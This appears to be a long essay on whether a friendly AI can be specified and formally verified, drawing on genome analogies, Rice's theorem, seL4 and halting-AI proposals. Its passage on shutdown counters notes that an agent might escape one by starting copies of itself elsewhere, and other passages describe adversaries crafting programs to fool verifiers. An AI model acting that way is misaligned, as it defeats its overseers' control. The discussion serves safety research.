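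The genome resembles a blueprint in some respects. The letters of a gene directly determine the sequence of a protein, and Mitchell and Cheney accept that the gene is "a kind of blueprint" for that protein. The Hox genes, which strongly affect the body's layout, lie along the chromosome in the same head-to-tail order as the regions they influence. Mayer finds this striking but doesn't count them as a blueprint, because their products shape the body only by interacting with many others.

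Readers of Mayer's post raised two objections. One reader asked who the cook was supposed to be, and another suggested that molecules in the cell act as idiot cooks who mindlessly follow very simple recipes. The second objection was that Dawkins had left out the oven. A frog embryo in a solution of mercury or alcohol develops abnormally even though its genes are intact. Mayer replied that recipes also depend on the right environment. That is a fair answer, but unlike a cookbook, which normally states the oven temperature, the genome doesn't describe the womb it needs.

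### A compressed model of the animal

Mitchell and Cheney think "recipe" describes the genome better than "blueprint" but explains little about how it works. They propose that the genome encodes a *generative model*, a compact store of information from which a suitable process can produce new examples of a type.

Their comparison is with an autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. The first half, the encoder, passes a picture of a horse through layers with fewer and fewer units until it reaches a narrow middle. The second half, the decoder, expands the result back into a picture. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the difference between the two pictures. The middle is too narrow to hold every detail, so it ends up holding what horses have in common. The numbers in the middle, called *latent variables*, need not each correspond to a part such as a leg or a mane. In a variational autoencoder,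 the middle holds probability distributions, and the decoder can use samples from them to draw horses that were in none of the training pictures.

On this view, evolution is the encoder, DNA is the narrow middle and the growing embryo is the decoder. The genome has about one bit for every 5,000 of the human body's roughly 30 trillion cells, so it can't list where each cell goes. It can be this small because much of development happens through physics and chemistry. Proteins fold and membranes stretch without instructions, and the genome only has to steer these processes.

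Other writers describe the genome in similar ways. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) compares it to a control system for individual cells. A growing limb, for example, starts with only the forerunners of bone and skin, and the other tissues form around them in response to their signals. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) calls evolution a lossy compression algorithm that stores regularities in ancestors' experience as rules for wiring a brain.

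In *Using Claude for science communication*, Nerlich (2024) wrote that the preprint had "caused quite a stir" and wondered how experts and laypeople would understand its metaphor. She then discussed the metaphor with a chatbot. Mitchell and Cheney had conceded that the term would mean little to the public, and had listed places where the analogy fails. An autoencoder starts from random weights and learns from examples, whereas an animal inherits the results of its ancestors' evolution. An embryo also has to build its own decoder, and the variation between animals comes from noise during development rather than from sampling in the middle layer.

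Whether the genome is a recipe or a set of latent variables in a generative model, it does not describe the finished animal. For the question of specification, that matters more than whether "generative model" is the best name. But if Mitchell and Cheney are right, the genome is even harder to inspect than a recipe. A programmer can go through quicksort line by line, but no particular stretch of the genome need correspond to a particular step of development.

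The genome's history included a test of sorts. *Generative Mechanisms* (Ellerman, 2021) distinguishes mechanisms that carry out a code, such as the machinery that turns DNA into proteins, from selectionist mechanisms, such as Darwinian evolution, which resemble search. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, and for kindness only where it helped with that.

### Changing one trait

If the genome were a blueprint, someone who wanted a kinder animal could look for the part that represents kindness and redraw it. The phrase "gene editing" suggests this picture. According to a historian cited in *Snip, snip, cure”?*, the phrase grew out of talk of the genome as the "book of life". The picture is roughly right for a few conditions, such as haemophilia and phenylketonuria, each caused by a fault in a single gene. *Genes in Development and Evolution* calls such cases unusual.

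Breeders regularly change one trait without disturbing the rest, even though most traits depend on very many genetic variants with tiny effects, most variants affect several traits, and the effect of one variant can depend on which others are present.

Suppose variant A adds 1 point to an animal's size and 1 point to its aggression, while variant B adds 1 point to size and subtracts 1 point from aggression. Each variant changes both traits, but together they add 2 points to size and leave aggression unchanged. Breeders find such combinations among thousands of variants by letting the largest animals breed, without knowing what any of the variants does. Mitchell and Cheney compare this with models that generate pictures of faces, where a user can change a person's age without changing the expression.

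Breeders can change a genome in a chosen direction without understanding it, but their method relies on measuring the grown animals. A tape measure is enough for size, but a breeder who wanted kindness would have to decide what to measure, and might end up with dogs that avoid biting only while the breeder is watching. The lack of a test becomes a practical problem as soon as anyone tries to improve the product.

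The sum in the example is also correct only if the effects add up. If B tripled A's effect on aggression, an animal with both variants would be 2 points more aggressive, and someone who had studied each variant alone would not have predicted it. More worryingly, Mitchell and Cheney mention that in altered circumstances, development can settle into forms that evolution never selected for and that are far from the usual ones. Their example is cancer. Success with small changes is therefore weak evidence about large ones.

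### Is source code like DNA?

A LessWrong discussion in 2011 tried to apply the comparison to AI. It began with a blog post, *why training a.i. isn’t like training your pets* (2011), which criticised warnings about unfriendly AI. XiXi shared it on the forum in *Link*, and the blogger joined the discussion to defend his view. He said nobody needs to train a machine with rewards and punishments, because a programmer can just tell it what not to do.

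He gave a short Java function that was meant to refuse to add two even numbers. It also refuses to add 3 and 4, because it adds only when both numbers are odd. The slip is harmless here, but it is awkward in an argument that programmers can rely on machines to do what they are told.

Another participant remarked that DNA contains programs that show up in brains. The blog's author denied this, saying that DNA only regulates which proteins a cell makes and that brains organise themselves from cellular signals and cues in the environment. He argued that source code is far more complete. The human equivalent would be a blueprint of how every cluster of cells in the body will react to anything that happens until death.

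His opponent replied that source code also needs a compiler and hardware, which supply much of the information that defines the running program, yet programmers treat a program and its source code as the same thing. The opponent also argued that if a program can write new code in response to what happens to it, as a human-level AI presumably could, its original source is no longer a useful blueprint of its reactions. The blog's author answered that a learning program needs no new code, only a routine that sets up new neural networks. The opponent couldn't see how this made such a program different in kind from a human with genes.

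The opponent seems to have been right on the main point, because a routine that sets up a network doesn't determine what the network will learn. But a programmer can usually run the same code twice under the same conditions and get the same result, while genetically identical animals turn out differently even in almost identical environments.

### Complete and unreadable

Today's AI models are mostly neural networks, whose behaviour depends on *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, notes that the weights and the network's architecture together specify its behaviour for every possible input. If the program picks its words partly at random, the weights and architecture fix the probabilities. The interpreter is software that multiplies and adds the numbers in the right order. Nothing in this process corresponds to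 a womb, so a file of weights leaves much less undetermined than a genome does. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* accordingly compares weights with the wiring of a newborn brain rather than with the genome.

A complete specification can still be very hard to understand. For instance, a cube can be defined as all points whose three coordinates lie between −1 and 1. This definition determines everything about the cube, including the fact that its rotations correspond exactly to the 24 ways of rearranging its four long diagonals, but many people could write it down without knowing that fact. The gap between having a specification and understanding it is much larger for a network. Anyone who has the weights can copy them perfectly, and copying requires no further understanding. But people may also want to know what the system is trying to do, or what it will do in a situation nobody has tried, and the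 weights don't make that clear. The gap grows if the system keeps learning, because even a full understanding of its present state might not tell them what it will be like later.

In *Weight Space Representation Learning with Neural Fields*, Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2025) write that people have traditionally seen weights as "opaque byproducts of optimization". They worked with small networks that each represent an image or a three-dimensional shape. By starting from a shared base network and restricting how it could change, they obtained weights whose structure reflected what the networks represented. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a field that treats weights as data to study. Some researchers in it train one network to predict facts about another from its weights, but according to Atkinson, much of this work has recovered training settings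 and test performance, which are very different from goals.

In 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, by Rikiya Takehi and others, found that leading AI models, GPT-6 Astra in particular, can interpret and modify a network's raw weights given to them as text. Willison, who described the paper, repeated one of its examples with a model on his laptop. These results make it harder to claim that weights are unreadable in principle. But 27 billion weights are far too many to paste into a prompt, and explaining what a small network computes is much easier than finding the goals of a large one.

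People can also turn a description into weights. In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) propose compiling a plain-language description of a task into a small neural program that runs on the user's own computer. Their examples are tasks that are hard to reduce to rules, such as picking out the important lines in a computer's log. The user gets a working program from a sentence, but the sentence doesn't say exactly which lines are important, and the weights don't show how the program decides. So although this looks like specification in both senses, the user has to look at which lines the program picks to find out whether it decides well.

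### Do decent people settle the matter?

One short argument that friendly AI must be possible to specify is that decent people exist, and each of them grew from a finite genome in a finite environment, so a finite specification of a decent mind exists.

The argument is sound as far as it goes. It shows that a decent mind is physically possible and that the instructions for growing one can be surprisingly short. Mahoney had estimated that a definition of friendly AI would take 10¹⁷ bits, about 16 million times the length of the human genome. The difference illustrates how much shorter a method can be than a definition. The two figures don't conflict, because the genome doesn't describe what ten billion people want, and it omits the egg and everything a child learns from others.

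The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because knowing that some text of the genome's length would produce a good mind gives us very little idea how to recognise that text. There are 2 to the power of 6.2 billion possible texts of that length, and presumably some would produce decent minds in a suitable cell, while others would produce cruel minds or almost any other kind.

People already have one set of instructions that has produced friendly minds, the human genome, but it only works in cells. To run it on a computer, a programmer would have to supply the chemistry and physics it depends on, and then a childhood. The childhood would also need the right kind of brain to work on. A kitten that grows up in a house full of books doesn't learn to read, and a machine might likewise fail to learn kindness from the treatment that teaches it to a child.

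Even in a living cell, a genome does not guarantee a kind person. A participant in the 2011 discussion observed that humans are mostly alike because they come from much the same recipe. That recipe has produced both kind and cruel people. A clone of an unusually kind woman would have her genes, but not her upbringing or the accidents of her development.

A perfect copy of her adult brain, if anyone could make one, would be a better bet, since it would start with her character and memories. But she has shown that she is decent only as one person among many others who can argue with her or refuse to help. Friendly AI is by definition highly capable, so its makers would have to make the copy faster or cleverer, or give it more power than she had. Suppose that she makes a seriously harmful choice once in 10,000 decisions, which might be quite good for a person. At that rate, a copy that made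 a million decisions a day would make 100 such choices a day. And we have no particular reason to expect the rate to stay the same once the makers have changed the brain, just as a breeder can't predict a large change from a few small ones.

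## Can friendliness be tested at all?

Suppose people have agreed on a definition of friendliness exact enough that every possible AI either meets it or fails it. They then know what to measure, unlike the dog breeder, but they still need a program that can measure it. Logicians have known since the 1950s that no program could do this correctly for every AI. This may matter less than it seems, because people don't need to test every AI.

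The result applies directly only if friendliness depends solely on an AI's outputs in response to its inputs. Whether something is good for humanity also depends on what happens in the world afterwards, but this is unlikely to make testing easier.

### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide any non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. "Stops on every input" is semantic, while "contains the word *if*" is not. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. A program *decides* a property if it correctly answers yes or no for every program in finite time.

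Friendliness is non-trivial as long as at least one program is friendly. If no program could be friendly, testing would be easy, because a verifier could reject every program.

The proof relies on the fact that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose a program D could do this. A programmer could then write a program G that takes in the code of any program *p* and uses D to determine whether *p* stops when given its own code as input. If *p* would stop, G runs forever; otherwise, G stops. Given its own code, G would therefore stop if and only if it didn't stop. This is impossible, so D cannot exist.

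Now suppose that a verifier V could decide friendliness, and let F be some friendly AI. To find out whether a program *a* stops on an input *i*, a programmer could write a new program T that does two things:

1. T runs *a* on *i* and ignores the result.
2. T then behaves exactly like F.

If *a* stops, T goes on to behave like F, so T is friendly. If *a* never stops, T never does anything, so it isn't a highly capable AI and fails the definition. V's verdict on T would therefore reveal whether *a* stops on *i*. V only has to read T's code, so it doesn't matter that running T might take for ever. Since the same trick works for every *a* and *i*, V would solve the halting problem, and so V cannot exist either. (If the definition counted a program that does nothing as friendly, the programmer could use a harmful program in place of F and swap the answers.)

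T might run *a* for a thousand years before starting to behave like F and still count as friendly under the theorem. A sensible definition would include a deadline, which makes the question decidable, though answering it might still take a lot of computation.

### From the theorem to advice about building AI

*Design, Implement and Verify*, a LessWrong post that treats friendliness as a predicate, used Rice's theorem to argue that the alignment problem, as people usually conceive it, is impossible. Its author noted that this argument seems to prove too much, since it would also rule out useful software. The author explained that programmers develop a program together with their understanding of why it works, and preferably with mechanical checks of some of its properties, rather than starting with an arbitrary program and trying to prove that it does what they want.

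The post concluded that people must design, build and verify an AI at the same time. It would be pointless to train one huge neural network and hope for the best, to try to verify an opaque system after somebody had finished it, or to try to solve alignment by thought alone. The post remarked that Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace could not have deduced Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws in modern processors, without anyone building computers.

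A critic in the comments applied the same argument to addition. Given a program M that may or may not stop, one can write another program that takes two numbers *a* and *b* and runs M for *a* steps. If M has stopped by then, the program returns *a* + *b* − 1, and otherwise *a* + *b*. This program adds correctly if and only if M never stops, so no verifier can determine, for every program, whether it adds two numbers. People still make calculators easily, because they need only one program that adds and can choose one they understand.

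The critic thought the post had jumped from a theorem about abstract machines to advice from a book on project management. This seems right. The theorem rules out a single verifier for all programs, but not a verifier for one particular kind of neural network, which has a regular structure. It also doesn't prevent people from studying finished programs. Security researchers regularly work out what malicious software does, even though its authors tried to hide it.

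The advice may still be good, since software is usually easier to check when its builders designed it to be checked. The author later defended the advice on roughly these grounds, arguing that inspecting inscrutable programs after they are built works badly for ordinary software and that AI will not be easier. Another participant replied that experience with ordinary software could mislead, because a failed program wastes time and money, while a failed general AI might kill everyone. The author agreed that nobody should build a full superhuman AI as a trial version.

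The critic also observed that the theorem doesn't apply to programs small enough to fit in the universe, because their memory is finite. A computer with *m* bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it receives no further input and hasn't stopped after that many steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. An observer could therefore find out whether it ever stops by waiting that long. But every extra bit doubles the number of states, so the wait is impractical for real computers.

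### Verifiers that abstain

A verifier that may answer "I don't know", as the critic suggested, can avoid all mistakes. It could accept a few programs for which people have proofs, reject a few that they have caught misbehaving, and abstain on the rest. Its usefulness depends on how many programs it abstains on.

Software engineers use such verifiers every day. In languages with strict types, the compiler rejects any program that it can't show to be free of certain errors, even if the program would have run correctly. Many websites don't let users post HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to check that a piece of HTML is harmless. They offer a simpler notation in which users can do less damage. In both cases, people can only write code in a form that the verifier can check.

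In the preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies how complete such a verifier can be. He imagines a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether the program may run. The programs can express any computation and have no time limit, and every verdict needs finite evidence that a machine can check. One rule is that a program must never perform a certain action. Anyone who runs a program that breaks this rule will eventually see the violation, but no amount of watching can show that a program will never break it, since the next step might be the forbidden action.

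Pérez-Acle proves that no sound verifier of this kind accepts every safe program, and shows how to build a safe program that a given verifier never accepts. Let *q* be a program that searches all possible evidence for any that would make the verifier accept *q*, and performs the forbidden action if it finds some. If the verifier could accept *q*, then *q* would perform the action, and the verifier would be unsound. So a sound verifier never accepts *q*, the search never succeeds, and *q* is safe. He built such programs for four simple verifiers of 64 to 409 characters, and each program was about 940 characters longer than its verifier.

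Someone who follows this argument knows that *q* is safe and can add it to the verifier's list. But the extended verifier is a new program, with its own *q*. People can keep improving a verifier this way forever without completing it.

There is little reason to mind, because *q* is useless. Pérez-Acle makes a similar point by distinguishing the programs a gatekeeper must admit, *O*, from all those that are safe to admit, *P*. The gatekeeper needs a set *A* with *O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*, and a way to check membership in *A*. Linux has a verifier like this for small programs that extend its core, and it admits only those it can prove safe. Someone who wants a friendly AI might be satisfied with an *O* that contains a single system.

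However, friendliness is harder to test than whether a program never performs a particular action. Another of his rules requires a program to answer every request eventually. No verifier can confirm every program that keeps this rule, or every program that breaks it. An AI that has answered so far may ignore the next request, and one that hasn't answered yet may only be slow. "Good on the whole" resembles this rule because later benefits might outweigh early harms, or the reverse. Even a long record of bad behaviour wouldn't strictly prove that an AI is unfriendly, unless the definition treats some harms as impossible to outweigh.

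### One program at a time

None of these theorems rules out a proof about a particular program. Any single program either halts or doesn't, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" trivially gives the correct answer, though people may not know which.

Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is short and easy to understand. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to prove or refute for centuries. His test ran the program for up to a million steps and found nothing wrong, which is unsurprising, since nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸.

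Some safe programs may have no proof of safety at all. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, another preprint, stresses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If a program can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, those axioms can neither prove nor refute some statements. Some of these are true statements that a particular program is safe. So even an ideal mathematician working from fixed axioms would have to abstain on some safe programs.

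Someone designing a program can largely avoid both problems. A sensible engineer would not make the safety of a nuclear reactor depend on Goldbach's conjecture. But people who receive someone else's program can't choose what its safety depends on, and training may produce an AI whose good behaviour depends on facts that nobody would have chosen to rely on.

### Making one and checking any

The comparison with P versus NP suggests that checking something should at least be easier than making it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected on LessWrong that people get this intuition from problems in NP, which are by definition problems whose solutions are easy to check. He remarked that it is much less impressive to claim only that checking is easier than solving among problems for which checking is easy.

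He gave a problem where the order is reversed, and solutions are harder to verify than to generate. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as "print 7, then stop", but no program can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

Generating a program and verifying one are not quite comparable, because the person generating it can choose which program to write, whereas the verifier has to handle whatever program they are given. Some programs, such as "Print 7, then stop", are as easy to check as to write. A commenter offered a fairer comparison. Multiplying the primes 101 and 103 takes seconds, but someone given only the product, 10,403, has to factor it to confirm that it is a product of two primes, and factoring is slow for large numbers.

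Even here, the person who made the number can make checking easy by supplying its factors, just as a programmer can supply a proof that a program halts. Several of Wentworth's readers thought "verify" should mean checking a solution together with its evidence, as it does in the definition of NP.

Another commenter proposed rejecting unclear cases. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and somebody brings you one that is 6.0000001 inches. You would need very precise instruments, and perhaps some philosophy, to decide whether it qualifies, but you can just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if you ask for a program that halts and receive one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, you can ask for another.

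Wentworth replied that this is less promising if an adversary picks the cases. The adversary will avoid programs that look doubtful and search for one that seems obviously fine and fools both the verifier and the person who relies on it.

The commenter accepted that a defender has to watch everything while an attacker needs only one hidden flaw, but thought a second check would help. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security flaw, but usually easy to confirm a flaw that somebody has pointed out, and people could use AI systems to point out flaws. Another participant asked how this would ever end. After each repair, the program's owner still wants to know whether any flaws remain, and can't learn that from a list of confirmed flaws.

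Wentworth added that if some flaws were too hard to confirm even after someone explained them, people would mostly fail to notice them, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. He took juries' unreliable verdicts as a sign that ordinary people often can't follow a correct objection to a bad argument. Someone else thought juries probably go wrong for other reasons.

If a program counts as a clear case whenever a person finds it obvious, an adversary can exploit that person's judgment. Requiring a formal proof that a sound checker accepts prevents this, because an adversary who sends a confusing program still needs a valid proof. Asking again then works even against an adversary, though they may never send anything acceptable. The proof must also suit a system of unknown origin. Yudkowsky had in mind proof methods for a system that trusted builders had developed from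 simple beginnings. In 2010 he told the researcher Paul Christiano that these methods would not work on a finished system from a hostile source, which would need considerably stronger ones.

### Writing the program and its proof together

Verifying a program after writing it may require a long and clumsy proof. If the program contains a subtle mistake, the programmer may spend a long time on the proof before realising that it can't succeed. In *program derivation*, programmers avoid this by starting from a formal definition of the result, which a computer usually can't run. They rewrite the definition using mathematically correct rules until a computer can run it, so they finish the program and the proof at the same time.

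Another approach is to prove that a suitable output exists for every input, then extract a program from the proof. This works if the proof is *constructive*, meaning it shows that something exists by giving a way to find it. Rocq, a proof-checking system formerly called Coq, can extract programs from such proofs.

Kreitz, in *Derivation of a Fast Integer Square Root Algorithm*, uses the example of a square root in whole numbers. The definition is that for every natural number *n* there is a natural number *r* with

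*r*² ≤ *n* < (*r* + 1)².

For *n* = 10, the answer is *r* = 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16. The definition makes a good test, but it contains no hint about how to find *r*.

The standard proof is by induction. For *n* = 0, the root is 0. Now suppose that *r* is the root of *n*. If (*r* + 1)² is greater than *n* + 1, then *r* is also the root of *n* + 1. Otherwise, the root of *n* + 1 is *r* + 1, because (*r* + 1)² is at most *n* + 1, and *n* + 1 is less than (*r* + 2)² since *n* is less than (*r* + 1)². So a root exists for every *n*.

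The proof is also a program, which starts with *r* = 0, counts from 1 to *n*, and adds one to *r* whenever (*r* + 1)² is no greater than the current number. With *n* = 10, *r* goes up at 1, 4 and 9, and ends at 3. Nobody needs to test this program, because the same argument produced it and shows that it works.

This program takes a million rounds when *n* is a million, but a different proof of the same statement gives a faster one. Kreitz derives efficient algorithms by using more advanced forms of induction. One such induction goes from a quarter of *n*, rounded down, to *n*. If *r* is the root of the quarter, then the root of *n* is either 2*r* or 2*r* + 1, and one comparison determines which. For *n* = 10, the quarters are 2 and 0, and the roots, starting from the smallest number, are 0, 1 and 3. For *n* = 1,000,000, this method takes ten rounds.

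Programmers can also write the code themselves and put the proof into it as they go. Marché's *Integer square root* does this with Why3, a tool for verifying programs. His program states the same definition as a predicate, then counts upwards until the next square exceeds *n*, which takes about a thousand rounds when *n* is a million. He attaches *invariants* to the loop, which are statements that must be true in every round. One is that the square of the current count is no greater than *n*. The tool uses the invariants to check that the result meets the definition when the loop ends.

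As with sorting, several programs meet the same definition. The recipe came from the proof, which somebody had to think of. Rice's theorem still holds, and nobody will ever derive some of the correct programs, but someone who needs square roots needs only one that has been derived.

To derive a friendly AI in this way, its builders would need a formal definition of friendliness and a proof that covers every part of the system. But training sets the weights of today's AI models, and nobody can justify each weight. Developers could rigorously derive the training program and still know little about the model it produces. They could instead derive a small program that controls a large model, which would require them to prove much less.

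### What a deadline costs

Real programs have limited time, and Pérez-Acle shows that this makes his rules decidable. To find out whether a program performs the forbidden action within *T* steps, anyone can run it in isolation for *T* steps and watch.

For some programs, a checker that is always right needs roughly all the time allowed. A programmer can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the verdict is "safe", the program performs the forbidden action, and if the verdict is "unsafe", it does nothing. If the checker finished well before the deadline, the program would have time to do this, and the verdict would be wrong. The proof assumes that programs can simulate each other efficiently and refer to their own code, as they can on ordinary computers.

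Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers against programs of this kind, with deadlines from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program all the way to the deadline was always right, and the seven faster ones were always wrong. He then ran 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. An eight-step test missed up to 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, depending on the programs' length, but a 128-step test missed none. So a short test usually works unless someone has written the program to defeat it. He doesn't claim that a short test would work for AI agents, and these results don't show that it would, because agents aren't random strings of instructions.

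His time limit applies to a rule about one run. A verifier of friendliness must also consider every input, which can take a long time even when each run is short. In the preprint *The Alignment Trap* (2025), Yao claims that verifying safety is coNP-complete. Roughly, anyone who has an input on which a system does harm can quickly confirm that it is unsafe, but showing that it is safe means ruling out harm on every input. Suppose an AI behaves well unless its input is an assignment of true and false to variables that satisfies a particular 3-SAT formula. The AI is safe exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method can determine this for every formula.

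Yao assumes that the systems are flexible enough to compute any yes-or-no function on a large finite set of inputs, and that "safe" means safe on every possible input. At the time, he described a check of his core theorems in Lean as still in progress. Even if the theorem is right, it doesn't show that systems designed to be easy to verify are hard to verify. People can also still estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use. If an AI makes no mistake on three million randomly chosen requests, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than one in a million requests of that sort. This doesn't guarantee safety in the worst case, because an adversary wouldn't choose requests at random.

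His broader claim, that safe and highly capable AI is a logical contradiction, is much weaker. One of his arguments is that safe systems have measure zero among all possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. But measure zero is much less of a problem for someone who knows what they are looking for than for someone choosing at random. The points on a line, for example, have measure zero in the plane, but anyone can name one.

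*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), also a preprint, collects several results of this type. In one, Agarwal (2026) finds that deciding whether a non-trivial alignment property holds for all inputs is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT, for *feed-forward* neural networks, in which data passes once from input to output. The problem is undecidable for architectures that can carry out any computation. Großmann believes that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but acknowledges that these worst-case results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

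### AI that always halts

One response is to build only systems that are certain to stop, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025). They assume that people already have a judge function *J*(*i*, *o*), a program that correctly determines whether output *o* is acceptable for input *i*. They then ask whether an AI's outputs will always pass this test. By Rice's theorem, no program can answer this for every AI, but people can start with parts that have proofs and combine them in ways that keep the proofs valid.

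A feed-forward network always halts, because it carries out a fixed number of operations. If its input has *L* bits, a computer could run the network and the judge on all 2ᴸ possible inputs, so the question is decidable. But for a text of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ inputs to try. Running a network in a loop can remove the guarantee that it halts. A chatbot produces one piece of text after another, and its makers force it to stop after a fixed number of pieces. An agent that calls the chatbot repeatedly until it has finished a task may never stop, even though each call does.

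Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that shuts the whole system down after a set number of steps, or a utility function that penalizes continuing. In the second version, utility is *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*), the reward for reaching state *s* minus a penalty that grows with time *t* and eventually exceeds any possible reward. If rewards never exceed 100 and the penalty is *e*ᵗ, with *t* in hours, continuing has negative utility after about 4.6 hours.

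The counter is a better idea than a penalty in the utility function, which stops only a system that maximises that function. Whether an AI has the goals its makers intended is part of what they wanted to test. A counter works whatever the system's goals are, as long as the system can't interfere with it. But it can shut down only the computers it controls, so it doesn't help much if the agent has started a copy of itself elsewhere.

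The paper states several of its limits. It restates established theorems and contains no experiments, so peer review adds little to what logicians already knew. If a system halts, its alignment is decidable, but the system may still be misaligned, and the check may be impossible to finish in practice.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that halting helps only with one fixed system. He concedes that people can in principle verify a single finite system at a single moment. But he takes a truly general AI to be one that can carry out any computation and keeps rewriting itself, so people would also have to know that each new version is safe. Remaining safe after the next rewrite is also a non-trivial property of programs, and he applies Rice's theorem to it too. He concludes that only an AI whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such an AI is no longer general.

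This conclusion goes further than his theorem, which rules out only a method that judges every self-modifying system correctly. It doesn't rule out a system that changes itself only when it has a proof that the new version is safe. Such a system would have to forgo some harmless improvements, and Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality. But people also refuse to do things they can't be sure are safe, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. He also argues that any supervisor able to check a general AI must itself be a general AI, and so needs its own supervisor. This doesn't follow if the AI has to supply proofs, because a simple program can check a proof that it could never have found.

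Melo and colleagues also describe a way to avoid verifying the AI. A filter runs the judge on each output, lets acceptable ones through, and replaces the others with a stock reply that the judge accepts. This works for any AI that always halts, however opaque it is, because the proof concerns only the filter. People could derive the filter as rigorously as a program that computes square roots. The stock reply would replace some useful answers, and a judge that looked at each output separately might miss a harmful plan spread over many harmless-looking steps. But according to Melo and colleagues, the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge.

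## Can anyone write the right test?

The filter that Melo and colleagues proposed needs a judge, a program that determines whether an output is acceptable, and somebody has to write it. If a proof then shows that every output of some AI will pass, the AI has the property that the judge tests for. The proof can't show whether people wanted that property, because it starts from the property as written and never refers to what the judge's author had in mind.

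*seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, uses a very short program to show how testing can mislead. The program takes two whole numbers, *x* and *y*. It divides *x* by *y* if *x* is smaller than *y*, and otherwise divides *y* by *x*, ignoring any remainder. A tester who tries 4 and 2, then 8 and 16, has run every part of the program without trouble, but 0 and −1 make it divide by zero.

A programmer could add a check for zero, then prove that the program never divides by zero. But perhaps the customer wanted to divide the larger number by the smaller. Then the answer for 8 and 16 should be 2, but the program gives 0. The proof is still valid because it only covers division by zero, and more proofs of that kind won't close this specification gap.

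### What the seL4 proof covers

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so any bug in it can do almost unlimited damage. seL4 is a small kernel of about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In 2009 Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that its C code behaves only as its specification allows.

They wrote the specification in two layers. The abstract one describes what the kernel does but leaves open how. For example, when the kernel chooses which program to run next, the abstract specification lets it pick any program that is ready, or an "idle thread" that does nothing. The more detailed specification requires programs to take turns in order of priority. The proof shows that every step of the C code matches a step that the detailed specification allows, and that each of those steps matches one that the abstract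 specification allows.

A kernel that always picked the idle thread would satisfy the abstract rule but never run a user's program. The detailed specification excludes this, so a customer who cares whether programs run has to read that specification too.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. It also didn't show that seL4 was secure. Klein and colleagues pointed out that this would first require a formal definition of "secure", which depends on what people use the system for. The team later proved that the specification implies two standard security properties, integrity (nobody can change data without permission) and confidentiality (nobody can read it without permission).

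Even these leave a gap, because the confidentiality proof does not cover timing, according to *The Proof*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4. If some operation takes longer when a secret digit is 1 than when it is 0, a program with a clock might learn the digit, and the theorem would still be true. The group warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

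The abstract specification took about 4 person-months and the proof about 20 person-years, or 60 times as much work. Nearly half of the work on the proof went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* estimates that the 200,000 lines of proof would make a stack of paper half a metre high.

The specification took little effort to write, but the first version had mistakes. While proving that the two layers agreed, the team made roughly 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the detailed one. About half dealt with bugs in the design, such as missing checks on user input, and the rest made the proof easier. So attempting a proof is a good way to find mistakes in a specification, at least when they conflict with something else people have written down. If the designers had made the same wrong assumption about users in both layers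 and in the code, the proof would still have succeeded.

Changing one's mind afterwards can take a lot of work. The team once added a feature that affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but it broke assumptions that much of the proof relied on. Repairing the proof took about a person-year.

When people can state what they want, though, proofs work very well. The team found 160 bugs in seL4's C code, only 16 of them through testing and early use. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. CompCert, a C compiler, also comes with a proof. The seL4 project's website quotes researchers who spent about six years of computing time looking for programs that compilers translate wrongly. As of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler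 they had tested for which they couldn't find such a program. It helps that a compiler has an unusually clear purpose, which is to produce a program that does what the original does.

### The refrigerator and the contractor

It is much less clear whether anyone can write the right test for friendliness. John Wentworth, who had objected that checking is not always easier than making, gave two everyday examples where writing the test is the hard part.

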